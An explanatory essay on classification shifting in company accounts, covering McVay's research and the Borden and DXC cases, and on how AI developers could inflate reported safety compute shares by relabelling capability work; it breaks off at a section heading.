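# Classification shifting and the relabelling of AI capability work as safety spending

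## What classification shifting is and why a safety spending figure is open to it

Classification shifting means deliberately reporting a cost or revenue in the wrong category to make a figure that outsiders watch look better, without changing the total. For example, a company might book part of its ordinary marketing budget as a restructuring charge. A reader who excludes restructuring charges when judging the business will then think it more profitable than it is.

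Accounting researchers treat classification shifting as a form of earnings management, which means misrepresenting or masking a company's real performance. In *Earnings Management Using Classification Shifting*, McVay (2006) described it as a tool that earlier research had largely ignored. The literature has since grown, and Vernando and Mustakini (2025) reviewed 92 articles on the subject in *Earnings and cash flow management using classification shifting*.

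Classification shifting can happen beyond company profits, wherever an organisation reports its spending by category and outsiders care about the size of one category. Developers of advanced AI models are starting to fit this description. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* disclosed how the company, one of the leading developers, allocates its computing capacity. Some outside researchers want developers to commit a minimum share of that capacity to safety research. A developer that counted other work as safety to raise its figure would be relabelling, which is classification shifting into a category the reporter wants to look large. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this, but the concern is that such a figure makes it possible.

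### The lines of an income statement

An income statement starts with sales and subtracts groups of costs in turn to reach net income, the bottom line. Core expenses, the recurring costs of running the business, come near the top. McVay defines them as cost of goods sold (what a company pays to make or buy the things it sells) plus selling, general and administrative expenses, which include marketing and head-office costs. Sales minus core expenses gives core earnings, from which depreciation (the annual charge for equipment wearing out) and special items have not yet been subtracted.

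Special items are charges or gains that arise from a company's continuing business but are unusual or infrequent. They include inventory write-offs, losses on the sale of equipment and the one-time costs of a restructuring. Research and development, the cost of devising new products, often has its own line, and readers associate it with future benefits. McVay thought managers probably use that line for shifting too, but tested only special items.

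Readers use a line's position on the income statement to forecast. Lines closer to sales tend to be more permanent, and McVay cites several studies in which investors weighted the lines differently. Readers are therefore likely to expect a cost of 10 to recur next year if it appears in core expenses, but to treat it as bad luck if it appears in special items.

Many companies also publish performance figures that they define themselves, often by leaving something out. These are called non-GAAP measures because they fall outside generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the rules for American company accounts. There can be good reasons for leaving something out. Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026 with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's reported loss of about $80 billion came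 from revaluing notes as its stock rose, while cash flow in the first half of the year was positive by $3.9 billion. Readers had to look beyond the reported loss to see how the business was doing. Mowshowitz also gives an "adjusted operating margin" of 11 per cent for the third quarter, the meaning of which depends on what the company adjusted.

Classification shifting differs from openly excluding a cost from earnings. In 2001 the network equipment maker Cisco Systems wrote off $2.77 billion of inventory. It included the charge in cost of goods sold in its income statement, then excluded it from the pro forma earnings (an older term for non-GAAP earnings) in its press release. Anyone with both documents could see the exclusion and reverse it. Classification shifting happens earlier, within the accounts themselves. McVay points out that recording an ordinary cost as a special item helps disguise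 it, whereas investors can easily spot and reverse some pro forma exclusions.

### A worked example

A hypothetical company has sales of 1,000, core expenses of 850 and special items of 50, with no depreciation, interest or tax. Its managers move 10 from core expenses to special items.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Core expenses | 850 | 840 |
| Core earnings | 150 | 160 |
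| Special items | 50 | 60 |
| Net income | 100 | 100 |

The managers have raised core earnings by nearly seven per cent by moving a little over one per cent of core expenses into special items. Stock analysts typically leave special items out of the earnings they forecast, so if they had forecast 158, the company now beats a forecast it would have missed. The shift would be pointless for someone who reads only net income, as McVay concedes.

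A restructuring or merger gives managers many opportunities to misclassify ordinary expenses, because it produces one large charge made up of many smaller costs. They can include severance pay that the company would have owed anyway, or more of the legal bill than the restructuring caused. McVay also mentions the cost of preparing computers for the year 2000, which might include the salaries of permanent technology staff. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, determined that Borden, Inc. had put $192 million of marketing expenses into a restructuring charge.

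### Other routes to the same figure, and why this one is cheap

Managers who want core earnings of 160 could use accrual management, which moves income between periods. They might record 10 of next year's sales early. This raises core earnings to 160 and net income to 110, but it lowers next year's income by 10 because the company has already counted those sales. McVay calls this a one-to-one cost.

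They could also change what the company does. Suppose they cancel 10 of advertising. Core earnings again become 160 and net income 110, but the company loses whatever sales the advertising would have brought in. Cutting research similarly raises net income, but the loss comes later, when the company lacks the products the research would have produced. Economists and accountants call this real earnings management. It breaks no accounting rule, so it is safer for the managers than accrual management, though not necessarily for the company.

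Classification shifting has neither of these drawbacks. It moves no income between years, so nothing reverses, and the company keeps its advertising and research. Because net income stays at 100, McVay expects auditors and regulators to look less hard. An auditor who does look may still struggle to tell where an expense belongs, because the paperwork can be too general. Auditors would normally notice a sudden jump in profit margins, but companies that report large special items tend to be doing badly, so even an inflated margin may be lower than last year's and the industry's.

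Shifting expenses makes the next year's target harder to meet, though. In the example, core expenses are 850 again the next year, and core earnings fall back to 150 unless the managers shift expenses again, but investors now expect 160. Managers therefore have reason to save shifting for the years when it is most useful, and McVay found more of it where it allowed a company to meet the analysts' forecast.

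How much managers shift also depends on what other ways they have to manage earnings. *Earnings Management Constraints and Classification Shifting* reports that managers were more likely to shift categories when poor finances, a low market share or high institutional ownership limited their ability to change real activity. If this is right, closing off one method may push managers towards another. Changes in real activity also make shifting harder to measure from outside. A company in trouble may temporarily cut its discretionary spending in the same year that it reports a special item, which makes its core earnings look surprisingly good although nobody has misclassified anything. Nagar and Sen, in *Classification Shifting*, try to improve McVay's model to deal with this problem.

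### Emptying a category and filling one

Borden's managers wanted to report lower core expenses, so they moved some marketing costs into a category that readers would discount. It made little difference to them whether that was a restructuring charge or some other special item.

In relabelling, by contrast, the reporter wants a category to be large and looks for things to put in it. Malikov, Manson and Coakley, in *Earnings management using classification shifting of revenues*, studied 12,804 annual observations of companies listed in Britain between 1995 and 2014, and concluded that companies reported revenue from outside their main business as operating revenue. A company that receives a tax credit for research has a similar motive to label more of its spending as research.

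Accounting scholars know less about shifting items into a category to enlarge it than about shifting them out to shrink it. Vernando and Mustakini found that most studies concern shifts that raise income, and judged that the methods for studying revenue shifting still need validation. So we can't assume that the results on special items apply to a category like research or safety, and there are at least two reasons to expect a difference.

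A safety spending figure is open to classification shifting partly because a small addition to a small category raises it by a large proportion. If safety takes 6 per cent of a research budget and the developer reclassifies another one per cent of the budget as safety, the safety figure grows by a sixth, while the rest of the budget shrinks from 94 to 93 per cent, which hardly anyone would notice.

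The other is that filling a safety category with other costs is harder to detect. Special items are by definition unusual or infrequent, so an ordinary cost hidden there is exposed when it recurs the following year, and McVay relies on this to test for shifting. People expect safety spending to continue, so a capability project that a developer books as safety year after year looks like a steady commitment.

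### What a safety figure would count

AI developers' largest cost is usually compute, the computing capacity they use to train, test and run their models. The research group Epoch AI divides OpenAI's compute use into research, training and inference (running a trained model to produce answers). Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from a very large body of text and other data. In post-training, the developer trains it further to follow instructions, use tools, reason through problems and decline certain requests. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves. Capability work is any work meant to make a model more able, or more useful as a product.

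A safety spending figure is open to classification shifting because much of this work serves two purposes. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user never wanted, and also makes it easier to sell. An evaluation of whether a model can break into computer systems measures a danger, and the developer's engineers can also use it to judge how good the model is at programming. Such dual-purpose work differs from sole-purpose safety work, which a developer would not pay for if reducing risk were not a goal. A single training run can contain both kinds of work, and the chips cost the same for either.

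Two proposals from November 2026 show why the classification of this overlap matters. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want developers to publish regular, independently audited breakdowns of their compute. They count any compute that improves capabilities as "capabilities", even if the work also helps safety. In their illustrative breakdown, capability research takes 64 per cent of a company's compute and other research 4 per cent. Under a looser rule, the same company could report much more than 4 per cent as safety without changing its work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also ask for a classification that holds up when companies "adjust or reframe their activities" to avoid having them counted as capabilities.

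Dean and Larsen add that misclassification can happen without explicit deception. This complicates the definition of classification shifting, which requires intent. Staff who know that management would like a higher safety number may sincerely classify each doubtful case as safety spending. The published figure is the same as if they had misclassified the spending deliberately, and an outsider would struggle to tell the difference.

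A safety spending figure is usually reported safety spending as a share of a stated total, such as all research and development. Both amounts can be measured in compute instead of money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated safety work took about 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026. The estimate covers only one week and leaves out salaries. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the company's caveat that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so the share does not directly show how much effort goes into safety. The caveat is fair, but it also means that an honest share may look embarrassingly low, which gives a developer a respectable reason to want a broader definition of safety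 work.

So far, little depends on the safety spending figure. A required minimum would change that by giving companies a target to meet, as analysts' forecasts do for core earnings. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum compute shares for customers and for transparent safety research. Gan's own model suggests that committing to a fixed share before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capability. That exception is large because so much of the work is dual-purpose.

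McVay's reasons why shifting has few drawbacks for a company all seem to apply to safety spending, some more strongly. Relabelling a capability project as safety changes neither total spending nor net income, has no effect that reverses the next year, and doesn't require the developer to give up work it wanted to do. Misclassifying a core expense violates GAAP, but no accounting standard defines a safety line and developers' accounts don't have one, so an auditor of those accounts has little reason to ask what the company calls safety.

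AI developers have so far published too few safety figures to show how far organisations stretch a category when they gain from making it larger, who catches them, and whether the wording of the definition makes any difference. Company accounts, tax relief for research and American health insurance offer better evidence, because money has depended on how costs are classified there for years, and outsiders have gone back to check the classifications.

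## Operating costs reported as one-off charges or discontinued operations

Borden, the American food company that put marketing costs into a restructuring charge, restated $264.8 million of its 1992 charge after communications with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and left $377.2 million in place. It moved $145.5 million back into operating expenses, including marketing, environmental and litigation costs. That move did not change its net result for 1992, so this part was pure classification shifting. Borden removed the other $119.3 million from the 1992 charge altogether. About half of that was for restructuring programmes that it had since cancelled. The rest was for business integration, marketing and data systems, and Borden recorded it as a 1993 expense.

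So Borden had put some costs in the wrong line and others in the wrong year. The $192 million of marketing expenses that McVay cites is more than the total Borden moved back into operating expenses, which suggests that some of the marketing money was in the wrong year. Measuring classification shifting requires separating it from the movement of costs between years, which is hard.

Another SEC complaint, against the cable distributor Anicom, concerned a one-time charge that included a bank fee for breaching the terms of a loan and the cost of improving a computerised inventory system. Abernathy, Beyer and Rapley (2014), in *Earnings Management Constraints*, name Dell, Symbol Technologies and SafeNet among the companies that the SEC charged with presenting ordinary operating expenses as non-recurring. Enforcement cases don't show how common the practice is, because they include only companies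 that were caught. McVay looked for it in the accounts of thousands of companies that had not been accused of wrongdoing.

### Predicting what a company should have earned

An outsider can't see which invoices went into a restructuring charge. McVay therefore predicted each company's core earnings from other information and tested whether companies with larger special items beat the prediction by more. If managers move ordinary costs into special items, they inflate core earnings and special items by the same amount, so the two should rise together.

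The data came from Compustat, a database of company accounts. McVay had 76,901 firm-years (one company's figures for one year) between 1989 and 2002. She dropped companies with sales under $1 million and required at least 15 companies in each industry in each year, a condition that an industry with only a few firms, such as frontier AI development, might not meet. She then ran 599 regressions, one for each industry and year. A regression estimates how much one quantity typically changes with each of several others. This one was:

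CEₜ = β₀ + β₁CEₜ₋₁ + β₂ATOₜ + β₃ACCRUALSₜ₋₁ + β₄ACCRUALSₜ + β₅ΔSALESₜ + β₆NEGΔSALESₜ + εₜ

CE is core earnings divided by sales, and t is the year. The βs are weights that the regression estimates, and ε is the unexplained part. Accruals are the part of net income that has not been received as cash, which McVay calculates as net income (before extraordinary items) minus cash flow from operations, divided by sales.

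| Variable | What it measures | Why McVay included it | Median weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEₜ₋₁ | Last year's core earnings | Profitability tends to persist | 0.74 |
| ATOₜ | Sales divided by average net operating assets | Companies with high sales for their assets tend to have thinner margins | −0.002 |
| ACCRUALSₜ₋₁ | Last year's accruals | Earnings without cash behind them persist less | −0.18 |
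| ACCRUALSₜ | This year's accruals | Very good and very bad years bring large changes in accruals | 0.18 |
| ΔSALESₜ | Percentage change in sales | Growth spreads fixed costs over more sales | 0.05 |
| NEGΔSALESₜ | The same change if sales fell, otherwise zero | Companies cut costs in a decline more slowly than they add them in growth | 0.21 |

For example, if a company's sales grow by 10 per cent, its predicted core earnings rise by 0.5 per cent of sales. If its sales fall by 10 per cent, its predicted core earnings drop by 2.6 per cent of sales, because the last two weights both apply. In the median industry and year, the regression accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in core earnings.

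McVay predicted each company's core earnings using weights estimated from the other companies in its industry that year. The reported figure minus the prediction is the company's unexpected core earnings. This measure can't show whether an individual company has misclassified costs. The managers in the earlier worked example raised core earnings from 15 to 16 per cent of sales, but the standard deviation of unexpected core earnings in McVay's sample was almost 15 per cent of sales. A gain that small can't be distinguished from the effects of everything else that makes a company do better or worse than expected, and could be detected only in an average over many companies.

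### Testing for the gain and its reversal

McVay next ran a much simpler regression, with unexpected core earnings (UCE) on one side and special items as a share of sales (SI) on the other:

UCEₜ = α₀ + α₁SIₜ + εₜ

McVay counted charges as positive numbers and left out special gains. If companies shift expenses this way, α₁ should be positive. She estimated it at 0.022, meaning that core earnings were 2.2 cents higher than predicted for each extra dollar of special items. The t-statistic was 4.61, and researchers usually treat anything above about 2 as unlikely to be chance. McVay interprets the estimate to mean that about 2.2 per cent of reported special items were actually ordinary operating expenses.

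Without the prediction model, the relation reverses and larger charges go with lower core earnings, because companies that take large charges are usually in trouble. Where special items came to at least 5 per cent of sales, core earnings averaged minus 14 per cent of sales, against plus 9.5 per cent in the rest of the sample. The result therefore depends on how well the model allows for poor performance.

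The average shift was $287,000 per firm-year, or about half a cent a share, including the 69 per cent of firm-years with no special charge. In the 8,043 firm-years with special items of at least 5 per cent of sales, the average charge was $75.4 million, and 2.2 per cent of that is $1.66 million, or almost three cents a share. A few cents can matter a good deal, because in nearly half of the firm-years with a published analyst forecast, the company matched the forecast exactly or beat it by a single cent.

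Unexpectedly high core earnings could also have an innocent cause. A company that closes its worst factories takes a restructuring charge and may become more efficient straight away. That improvement should last, whereas a cost that managers have hidden in a special item should return to core expenses the next year. McVay therefore built a second model to predict the yearly change in core earnings. It uses much the same variables as the first, but adds the previous year's change in core earnings and replaces asset turnover with the change in asset turnover. She then tested whether companies with large special items in one year did worse than predicted in the next.

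The gain reversed with a coefficient of −0.010 (t = −2.24), less than half of the original 0.022. For companies with special items of at least 5 per cent of sales, the reversal was −0.025, slightly more than the gain.

McVay offers two reasons why the reversal in the full sample might be incomplete. First, managers may include some of next year's costs in this year's charge, as Borden did. If they shift $100 of this year's expenses and $25 of next year's, next year's core expenses rise by only $75. Second, managers may shift costs again the following year. The photography company Eastman Kodak reported "nonrecurring" losses in ten out of twelve years, and about 16 per cent of McVay's companies had special charges two years running. Without these companies, the reversal grew to −0.026, close to the original gain. For companies with another special item the following year, it was statistically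 indistinguishable from zero. A company that shifts the same costs every year would therefore go undetected by the reversal test, which is why McVay regards her estimate as a lower bound.

### Which charges and which companies

Operating costs are much easier to hide in some special items than in others. Ordinary salaries, for example, are easy to add to a restructuring charge but much harder to add to the loss on the sale of a building. McVay read the annual reports and earnings announcements for 190 firm-years of large American companies from 1996 to 2000, all with special items of at least 5 per cent of sales. She classified write-offs of goodwill, property and equipment, and losses on asset sales, as unsuitable for shifting, and all other special items as suitable.

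Each dollar of suitable special items came with 27 cents of unexpected core earnings, about 13 cents of which reversed the next year. Unsuitable special items came with about 2 cents, which was not statistically significant, and core earnings then improved by more than predicted. That improvement would be expected if closing or selling part of a business makes a company more efficient. The 27-cent estimate is over ten times the one for the full sample, but it comes from only 190 observations of large companies with large charges, so it may not hold for companies in general.

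McVay tested whether companies shifted more expenses when doing so helped them meet the analysts' forecast. She singled out companies that had met the forecast exactly or beaten it by one cent, since they were the most likely to have needed help. She estimated that 4.2 per cent of these companies' special items were really operating expenses, compared with 1.5 per cent for other companies. The difference disappeared when she instead looked at all companies that had met the forecast, including those that beat it comfortably.

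Growth companies' share prices fall particularly sharply when they miss a forecast. Among the fifth of companies with the highest market value relative to book value, McVay's estimate for those that had just met their forecast was 16.2 per cent, her largest outside the hand-collected sample. It applies to 4,800 firm-years. For slower-growing companies that had just met the forecast, the estimate was 1.4 per cent, no different from that for companies that had missed it or beaten it easily.

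The 16.2 per cent may not all reflect shifting. A growth company that takes a large charge and still meets its forecast must have had good core earnings, and shifting is only one possible reason for them. McVay's coefficients for the following year add up to a reversal of about 7.5 per cent of special items, so less than half of the gain went away.

### The problem with accruals

The most serious objection to McVay's result concerns the current year's accruals, which she included in her prediction to allow for poor performance. Many special items are accruals. When a company writes off a machine, its net income falls but no cash leaves the business, so the write-off is counted in accruals. Special items therefore help set the prediction, and McVay then tests whether the gap between predicted and actual results rises with those same special items.

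Suppose a company writes off equipment worth 10 per cent of its sales, and the write-off does not affect the rest of the business. Accruals fall by 10 per cent of sales. With a weight of 0.18 on current accruals, the prediction of core earnings falls by 1.8 per cent of sales. Actual core earnings do not change. The company now has a large special item and appears to have beaten the prediction by 1.8 per cent of sales, although nobody has misclassified anything.

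The reversal test doesn't avoid this problem. In the model for the next year's change, the previous year's accruals have a median weight of −0.15, so the same write-off raises the predicted change by 1.5 per cent of sales. When that improvement doesn't occur, the shortfall looks like hidden costs coming back.

This biases the results only if write-offs are a weaker sign of trouble in a business than other drops in accruals. In that case, the model lowers its prediction too far and creates the appearance of shifting. McVay raised this problem and re-estimated everything with different versions of the accruals variable. If classification shifting is occurring, the number in the middle column of this table should be positive and the one on the right negative.

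| Accruals in the model | Unexpected core earnings, same year | Unexpected change, next year |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.174 | 0.060 |
| Accruals before all special items | −0.069 | 0.052 |
| All accruals except an estimate of those from special items | −0.032 | 0.010 |
| All accruals | 0.022 | −0.010 |

Only the full model gives the predicted signs. McVay argues that the other versions don't allow for how badly these companies were doing, so poor performance hides any effect of shifting. This is plausible for the version with no accruals. It is less convincing for the version that excludes only special-item accruals, because that version keeps ordinary accruals as a measure of performance and still gives the wrong signs. However, McVay could only roughly estimate which accruals came from special items.

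Two other results gave her some support. Among companies with non-negative core earnings, where poor performance should matter less, the model without accruals gave a positive figure of 0.041. In the 190 hand-collected firm-years, also without accruals, each dollar of special items suitable for shifting came with about 9 cents of unexpected core earnings, a weak result (t = 1.44), followed by a clear reversal of 26 cents.

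The hand-collected sample is also the best answer to the objection that the result is only an artefact of accruals. Write-offs of equipment and goodwill are the purest accruals among special items, so such an artefact should be at least as strong for them as for restructuring charges. Yet in every version of the model, the charges suitable for shifting came with higher unexpected core earnings than the unsuitable ones. This doesn't settle the matter, because companies that write off goodwill may be in deeper trouble than companies that restructure, but the difference is harder to explain away than the average of 2.2 per cent.

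The other explanation is that companies in trouble cut spending temporarily, which could produce both the gain and, if the spending resumed the next year, the reversal. McVay found signs of shifting at every level of performance, whereas cuts by struggling companies would have produced them only near the bottom. Her results also held when she controlled for changes in research and development spending, though companies can cut many other kinds of spending.

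### Later attempts to repair the model

McVay called for a better model, and several researchers have tried to build one. Fan, Barua and colleagues (2010), in *Managing Earnings Using Classification Shifting*, used quarterly accounts and predicted core earnings without relying on accruals from special items, which removes the source of the objection. They still found shifting, and found it more likely in the fourth quarter. It was also more common where it helped companies reach any of several earnings benchmarks, and where managers seemed to have little room left to manage accruals.

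The fourth-quarter result fits the order in which managers can use each method. As Abernathy and colleagues explain, a company can only cut advertising or overproduce during the year. Managers can adjust accruals after the year ends, but this is riskier than at interim dates because auditors examine the annual accounts. Classification shifting is probably one of the last methods still available. They found in their regressions that shifting was more likely at companies whose balance sheets left less room to adjust accruals, and at companies for which analysts also forecast cash flow, which makes unusual accruals easier to notice. Shifting was less common at companies that had relied more on accruals or spending cuts, which suggests that managers treat the methods as substitutes.

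Nagar and Sen controlled for management decisions that affect discretionary expenses and inventory, including spending cuts, and still found shifting in data from 1990 to 2010. But they concluded that McVay's model seems to overstate the amount, because it doesn't allow enough for poor performance. They also report that their model detects shifting through the types of special item most suitable for it, while hers does not. This is hard to reconcile with McVay's hand-collected results, though the two studies may have sorted the charges differently. Using the more detailed categories that Compustat introduced in 2001, Nagar and Sen found that the amount of shifting had increased.

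Abdalla and Clubb (2024) tested the accruals objection most directly, in *Classification shifting using income-decreasing special items*. Their model tests whether including accruals causes bias and controls for other errors in measuring shifted costs. They found strong evidence of shifting and rejected the hypothesis that including accruals causes bias. Their estimates of the shifted costs also had the forecasting properties expected of shifted earnings. This is a useful check because a relabelled cost, unlike a true one-off, should continue to affect the business in later years.

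Fan and colleagues avoided the suspect accruals, Abdalla and Clubb tested whether accruals caused the result, and both studies found shifting. An artefact probably wouldn't survive both, so the evidence that some managers move ordinary costs into special items now looks fairly strong. The amount is much less certain. McVay thought 2.2 per cent was too low because her test misses repeated shifting, while Nagar and Sen thought her model overstated the amount.

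Researchers also disagree about whether investors recognise classification shifting. McVay found that companies with both large special items and unexpectedly high core earnings had stock returns about 9.6 per cent lower the following year, after controlling for other factors. She inferred that investors were surprised when the costs recurred, but the result was only weakly significant and disappeared when she included companies that analysts didn't follow. Abdalla and Clubb found that investors priced shifted costs more or less rationally. They also found possible mispricing of the remaining, genuine special items, but thought risk was the likelier explanation. Abernathy and colleagues cite one study in which the market overpriced the core earnings of companies that shifted costs, and another in which it rewarded British companies less for meeting analysts' expectations through shifting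 than for meeting them honestly.

Vernando and Mustakini reviewed the field and found far fewer studies of the consequences of shifting than of its causes. They said that studies of consequences need to deal with endogeneity, where the supposed cause may depend on the outcome or on something else that affects both. A struggling company, for example, is more likely both to take special charges and to have poor stock returns. They also say that researchers still need to rule out other mechanisms that could produce abnormal core earnings. Most of the literature assumes that managers shift costs opportunistically, but some managers may truthfully tell investors that they don't expect a cost to recur, and turn out to be wrong.

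### Charging costs to a business that is up for sale

Companies can also shift operating expenses into discontinued operations. When a company sells or closes part of its business, or puts it up for sale, it may have to report that part's profits and losses separately under this heading. Investors and analysts typically leave these results out when they judge the company, since they care about the businesses it is keeping. A food company that is selling its snack division could make the rest of the company look more profitable by charging some head-office salaries to that division. Discontinued operations are less common than special items. Between 2005 and 2014, 11.5 per cent of companies in Compustat reported them, whereas 31 per cent of McVay's firm-years had a special charge.

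Barua, Lin and Sbaraglia (2010), in *Earnings management using discontinued operations*, found that companies moved operating expenses into loss-making discontinued operations, and that managers used this to meet or beat analysts' forecasts. Their method was similar to McVay's and presumably has some of the same weaknesses.

*The Valuation of Discontinued Operations and Its Effect on Classification Shifting* (Kaplan, Kenchington and Wenzel, 2020) argues that companies shift costs only into loss-making discontinued operations because of the price a buyer will pay. Shifting usually carries little risk because nothing else depends on which category a cost goes into, but here it can affect the sale price. Loading extra costs onto a profitable division makes the rest of the company look better but risks reducing what the seller gets for the division. A buyer is likely to place less value on the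 earnings of a loss-making division, so the seller has less to lose by shifting costs there.

Barua and colleagues also studied an earlier rule change, SFAS 144, a 2001 accounting standard that allowed companies to treat smaller parts of a business as discontinued operations. Companies then reported discontinued operations more often, but the amount of shifting fell. It is not obvious why a looser definition would reduce shifting, but companies may be able to move fewer other costs into a small disposal than into a large one.

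### The narrower definition of 2014

In 2014 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, narrowed the definition of discontinued operations again. Compliance Week reported that under the old definition, even the sale of a single investment property counted as a discontinued operation. Property companies regularly had to move earnings out of continuing operations as they sold buildings, which disrupted the work of analysts who followed them.

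The new rule, Accounting Standards Update (ASU) 2014-08, restricts discontinued operations to disposals that amount to a strategic shift with a major effect on the company's operations and financial results. According to Deloitte, the rule's examples include disposing of a major line of business or a major geographical area. Journal of Accountancy's *FASB changes discontinued operations reporting guidance* (2014) predicted that companies would report fewer disposals this way. However, the FASB also loosened the rule by dropping two of the three old conditions, according to OnTarget CPA's *Reporting discontinued operations*. One of these required the company to have no significant continuing involvement in the business after disposing of it.

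BNN's *ASU 2014-08 Changes the Way Discontinued Operations are Reported* explains that users of accounts had complained that too many small disposals were reported as discontinued operations, which made the accounts confusing, and that the required disclosures had become expensive. The change is more useful as evidence because stopping classification shifting was not its main purpose, so regulators weren't responding to a particular rise in shifting that might have ended by itself.

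Researchers have since repeated the tests of Barua and colleagues on accounts from before and after the change. Under the new rules, the evidence of shifting through discontinued operations weakened substantially and was no longer statistically significant. The decline came mainly from large loss-making discontinued operations. Companies also reported discontinued operations less often and were less likely to report them year after year.

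Detectable shifting fell after the definition was narrowed, but the new wording may not explain all of the decline. The FASB also began requiring companies to list a discontinued business's main revenues and expenses, and its main classes of assets and liabilities, in a note to the accounts. A head-office salary is easier to spot in an itemised list than in a single total, so this disclosure may account for some of the decline. The narrower definition also left fewer discontinued operations to study, which makes any remaining shifting harder to detect statistically. Finally, the 2014 rule did not change the treatment of special items, so managers may have moved some of the costs there if they treat different methods of managing earnings as substitutes.

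The narrower definition also had a drawback. If a supermarket chain sells twenty shops and the sale is too small to count as a strategic shift, the results of those shops now stay in continuing operations, although the chain will not own them next year. Kang, Lin and Yeung (2018), in *Where is the Line?*, found that after the change core earnings became less persistent and investors responded to them less. Analysts' forecasts became less accurate and differed more from one another. A category that is harder to abuse may also exclude items that belong in it, making the main figure less informative.

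The new wording also leaves room for judgement. Deloitte called the guidance ambiguous and warned that companies would have to decide what counts as a strategic shift. Experience outside the United States suggests that companies use this kind of latitude. International accounting rules already limited discontinued operations to a major line of business or geographical area, without defining "major", and some companies have reported minor operations there anyway. *Classification shifting using discontinued operations and impact on core earnings* examined 48 Japanese companies that used the international rules between 2010 and 2018, and found that companies had moved operating expenses into discontinued operations to raise their core earnings. The study is small, with 317 firm-years, and relies mainly on McVay's model.

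## DXC Technology: a cost category with no written rule, 2018 to 2020

DXC Technology, an American provider of IT services, regularly left a group of costs out of its headline earnings without any internal rule on what belonged in the group. Companies that stretched the definition of discontinued operations, by contrast, had a written definition to work from. In the year to March 2019, DXC excluded $401 million before tax (DXC Technology, 2019). The SEC's administrative order, *In the Matter of DXC Technology Company* (2023), describes how ordinary expenses ended up in the category. DXC settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court has tested them. But the order covers individual costs and the people who approved them, which McVay's regressions could not.

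### One sentence for investors and nothing for staff

DXC was formed in April 2017, when Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) merged with most of Hewlett Packard Enterprise's Enterprise Services business. CSC had published earnings that excluded the costs of its deals. Most of its senior executives, and its controller, took the same jobs at DXC and kept the practice. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Continued SEC Scrutiny of Non-GAAP Disclosures* calls such exclusions relatively common, on the theory that one-off deal costs make it harder to compare the core business from one period to the next.

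DXC called these "transaction, separation and integration-related" (TSI) costs. It described them to investors in a single sentence, as costs "related to integration planning, financing, and advisory fees" for the merger and other acquisitions, plus the costs of separating its US public sector business. The SEC found that this sentence stayed the same for two years, while staff had no formal guidance on how to apply it. The controller's group, which reviewed the figures before publication, knew that DXC needed a policy. It circulated numerous drafts, some to the outside auditor, but DXC adopted none of them.

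Excluding TSI costs substantially raised the earnings figure that investors watched. For July to September 2018, DXC Technology (2018) reported earnings of $0.92 a share under GAAP and $2.02 on its own measure, and TSI costs made up 34 cents of the gap. Management knew that analysts based their published estimates on DXC's own measure.

Investors could see how much DXC Technology excluded. In its reconciliation for April to June 2019, a table linking its own measure to the GAAP figures, DXC subtracted $105 million of TSI costs from selling, general and administrative expenses. As with Cisco's inventory charge, the costs stayed in core expenses in the GAAP accounts, so a sceptical reader could add all $105 million back. But the reader couldn't separate the merger costs from anything else in the total.

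### How a cost got in

DXC's business units proposed costs for the category. If the financial planning group agreed to a cost, it no longer counted in the unit's internal profit and loss figures, so the unit looked more profitable even though DXC still paid it. The units therefore had a reason to propose any cost that might qualify. The SEC does not describe anyone in the process with a comparable reason to refuse.

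The planning group didn't ask units to write down why a cost qualified, which deal it related to, how large it would be or how long it would last. It didn't consistently record its own reasons for approving costs either. As staff left the units and the planning group, they took their knowledge of those reasons with them, and nobody reviewed old approvals from year to year. For some costs, it was no longer clear who had approved them or when, but they had a code for "integration" or "transaction" and were included in the next quarter's total.

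After each quarter ended, the planning group sent the controller's group a spreadsheet with tens of thousands of lines. It had no project or cost descriptions, and the controller's group had only a short time to review it before DXC published its earnings.

Many employees also apparently thought classification was someone else's job, according to Cooley PubCo, a law firm's blog. Some of the planning staff who gave the first approval believed that they had little or no oversight role and that the controller's group would decide what belonged in the public figures. The reviewers in the controller's group believed that the planning staff had examined the costs more thoroughly than they actually had. As a result, no one compared the costs with the sentence DXC had given investors.

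### What the category came to hold

The largest single example was the closure of a former CSC data centre, whose operations moved to a nearby centre from the other side of the merger. DXC counted more than $38 million of the closure expenses as TSI costs over six consecutive quarters. Before the merger, the landlord had told CSC that it was redeveloping the property and would not renew the lease, so CSC would have had to move out anyway.

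The move looked like integration because DXC was combining two facilities that had belonged to different companies. It didn't qualify because DXC would have paid for a move even without the merger. The same test separates sole-purpose safety work from the rest of an AI developer's research. In both cases, a reviewer can't apply the test by looking only at the work itself. For DXC, the reviewer needed to know about a landlord's decision made before the company existed.

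DXC also hired a consulting firm to calculate research and development tax credits that DXC might have missed, so that it could amend its tax returns as far back as 2015. The planning group told the controller's group that the project would standardise how the merged company calculated these credits, which would have made the project integration work. The contract required the consultants to find additional credits but not to standardise the calculation.

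From April to June 2019, the category also included part of the fees for DXC's required annual audit, the cost of complying with a new accounting standard on leases, expenses for possible business sales that never went through, and part of a litigation settlement with a former executive whom DXC had dismissed. The SEC found that none of these fitted the published description, and that DXC had also misclassified some of its internal labour costs.

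Internal labour is perhaps the hardest of these to judge. Employees who spend six months combining two payroll systems are doing integration work, but DXC would probably have paid many of them anyway. Without a written rule, a unit could charge their whole salaries to the merger, and a reviewer would have had no basis for saying which part was wrong.

### The assistant controller's questions

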